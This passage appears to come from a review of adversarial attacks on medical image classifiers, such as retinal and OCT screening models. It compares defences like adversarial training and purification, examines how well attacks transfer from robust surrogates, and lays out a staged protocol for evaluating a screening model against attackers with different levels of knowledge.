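The defence often failed against kinds of alteration that a network had not been trained on. In the grade-by-grade results, three networks were each trained on one kind of alteration, and each gave the right answer for all three grades when tested on that kind. When tested on the other two kinds, the networks were right in only 7 of 18 cases.

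Lal and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how well their defended network would resist a real attacker. They prepared the altered images in advance and don't report recomputing the attack on the network after its adversarial training, so they did not test an attack adapted to the defence. The network may have learned only to recognise the noise it had seen. They also don't describe a separately trained surrogate, so the experiment was not a clear black-box test. They don't say whether rotated copies of the same photograph could appear in both the training and test sets. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski object that a person would notice the adversarial alterations at first glance.

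Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, trained ordinary and robust ResNet-50 classifiers on 46,921 EyePACS photographs for use in generating realistic retinal images. They report a "considerable drop in accuracy" for the robust models, and combined ordinary and robust classifiers to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the OCT experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered scans from 95.2% to 88.7%. Under a strong PGD attack, the robust network was still 68% accurate, more than 46 percentage points better than the ordinary one.

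Defending against a universal pattern may sacrifice less accuracy. Hirano and colleagues repeatedly retrained Inception-v3 networks on images altered with such patterns, without reducing their ordinary accuracy. After five rounds, newly computed patterns changed 13.1% of answers on OCT scans, compared with 70.2% before retraining, but the network still misclassified about 40% of normal scans as macular oedema. Retraining helped only partly on chest X-rays and hardly at all on skin images.

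Another defence, called purification, tries to remove the noise before the image reaches the classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports tests of eight such methods on everyday photographs, with changes of up to 4 grey levels. PGD attacks that ignored the purifier succeeded on 5% to 33% of images, while those computed through a different, publicly known purifier succeeded on 58% to 96%. The classifier was the same behind every purifier, so the attacker knew everything except which purifier the target used, and keeping that secret gave little protection.

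### Do robust models make better surrogates?

An attacker can also apply adversarial training to the surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that attacks made with robust surrogates were more effective against both ordinary and robust targets. Fenaux and colleagues found that robust surrogates helped only against robust targets, and that a surrogate's degree of robustness didn't predict how well its attacks transferred on CIFAR-10.

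| Surrogate → target | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet: accuracy left | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet: extra errors | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10: extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 32.9% | 33.2 points | 71.4 points |
| Robust → ordinary | 26.6% | 8.2 points | 20.9 points |
| Ordinary → robust | 48.1% | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Robust → robust | 13.2% | 4.2 points | 9.0 points |

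The finding of no correlation covers a narrower question than the table does. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from the least to the most robust, and used each to attack the other defended networks. They were testing whether extra robustness helps attacks transfer when the surrogate is already somewhat robust. For the nine attacks, the correlations between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, correlations in that range don't rule out a moderate effect.

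The studies' real disagreement is about ordinary targets, and the different amounts of noise they used probably explain part of it. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks to withstand changes of 2 grey levels, then attacked with changes of 16. Fenaux and colleagues allowed 4 grey levels on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10, the usual limits for testing the defended networks they used.

Attacks made with robust surrogates can transfer better when large changes to the image are allowed. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD attacks with a limit of 16 grey levels fooled ordinary networks on an average of 78.5% of images when made with a robust Swin transformer, but on only 6.2% when made with an ordinary ResNet-50. With a limit of 4 grey levels, attacks made with a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary one on only 5.6% of images. The researchers warn that noise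 at the higher limit can spoil an image for many networks without exploiting a weakness they share.

The strength of the adversarial training may also matter. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that slightly robust surrogates worked best against ordinary networks, while more robust ones worked better against defended networks. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* attributes this to two opposing effects of adversarial training: it makes the surrogate's loss smoother, which helps transfer, but makes its gradients less like an ordinary target's. The networks that Awad and colleagues trained were only slightly robust, which is consistent with this explanation. But the least robust of the three defended surrogates in Fenaux and colleagues' main comparison did not work best against ordinary targets, so the explanation can't be complete.

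The studies also used different attacks. Awad and colleagues used one, which combines gradients from darker and brighter versions of the image, whereas Fenaux and colleagues averaged the results of nine. One of the nine, LGV, continues training the surrogate during the attack. Against ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, LGV did almost as much damage with the better-defended surrogates as with ordinary surrogates, perhaps because the extra training removed the defended surrogates' robustness.

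In both studies, attacks on a robust target worked better when the surrogate was also robust. A company that adopts adversarial training should therefore test its classifier against attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates. Tests that use only ordinary surrogates could make the defence look much stronger than it is.

### How to evaluate a screening model

An evaluation should include a worst-case test in which the tester knows everything about the system, including the weights, the preprocessing and any defence. Bortsova and colleagues draw on a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, which recommends adapting the attack to the defence and trying several types of attack. Bortsova and colleagues add that a company testing its own product may care more about likely attackers, who know less. That is reasonable, but the worst-case test shows what would happen if these details leaked.

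The tester also has to check that the attack works. With full access, PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM. If it doesn't, the attack may be faulty, or the defence may be hiding useful gradients without making the classifier robust. An attack that needs no gradients can help detect this. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes a security score for clinical models that combines FGSM with a gradient-free attack that counts the steps needed to reach the decision boundary from 50 test examples.

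The tester can then take away one kind of knowledge at a time, without restoring what earlier tests removed:

| Test | What the attacker no longer knows | How to build the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing is hidden | Use the target itself |
| 2 | Weights | Train a new network by the same recipe, on the same photographs |
| 3 | Training photographs | Use other patients, then other clinics and cameras |
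| 4 | Starting weights | Try random weights and several public pretrained ones |
| 5 | Architecture | Try several designs, including convolutional networks and transformers |
| 6 | Preprocessing | Try other image sizes and crops |
| 7 | Defence | Try ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates |

The order in which the tester hides information from the attacker affects the results. If the attack has already failed because the attacker lacks the right starting weights, hiding the architecture may appear to matter little. The tester should also hide each item on its own while leaving the others known. Each test needs several training runs, and the tester should report both the average and the most damaging result, because an attacker may get lucky in choosing a surrogate.

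Bortsova and colleagues recommend tuning the noise to the type of image and stating how the tester judged its visibility, ideally in a blinded test with clinicians. The tester should also repeat each attack with shuffled noise as a control.

The results should include separate counts of missed referrals and false alarms at the threshold the product uses, limited to photographs that the product classified correctly before the attack. A clinic could then see how many more patients with referable disease would be sent home under each assumption about the attacker.
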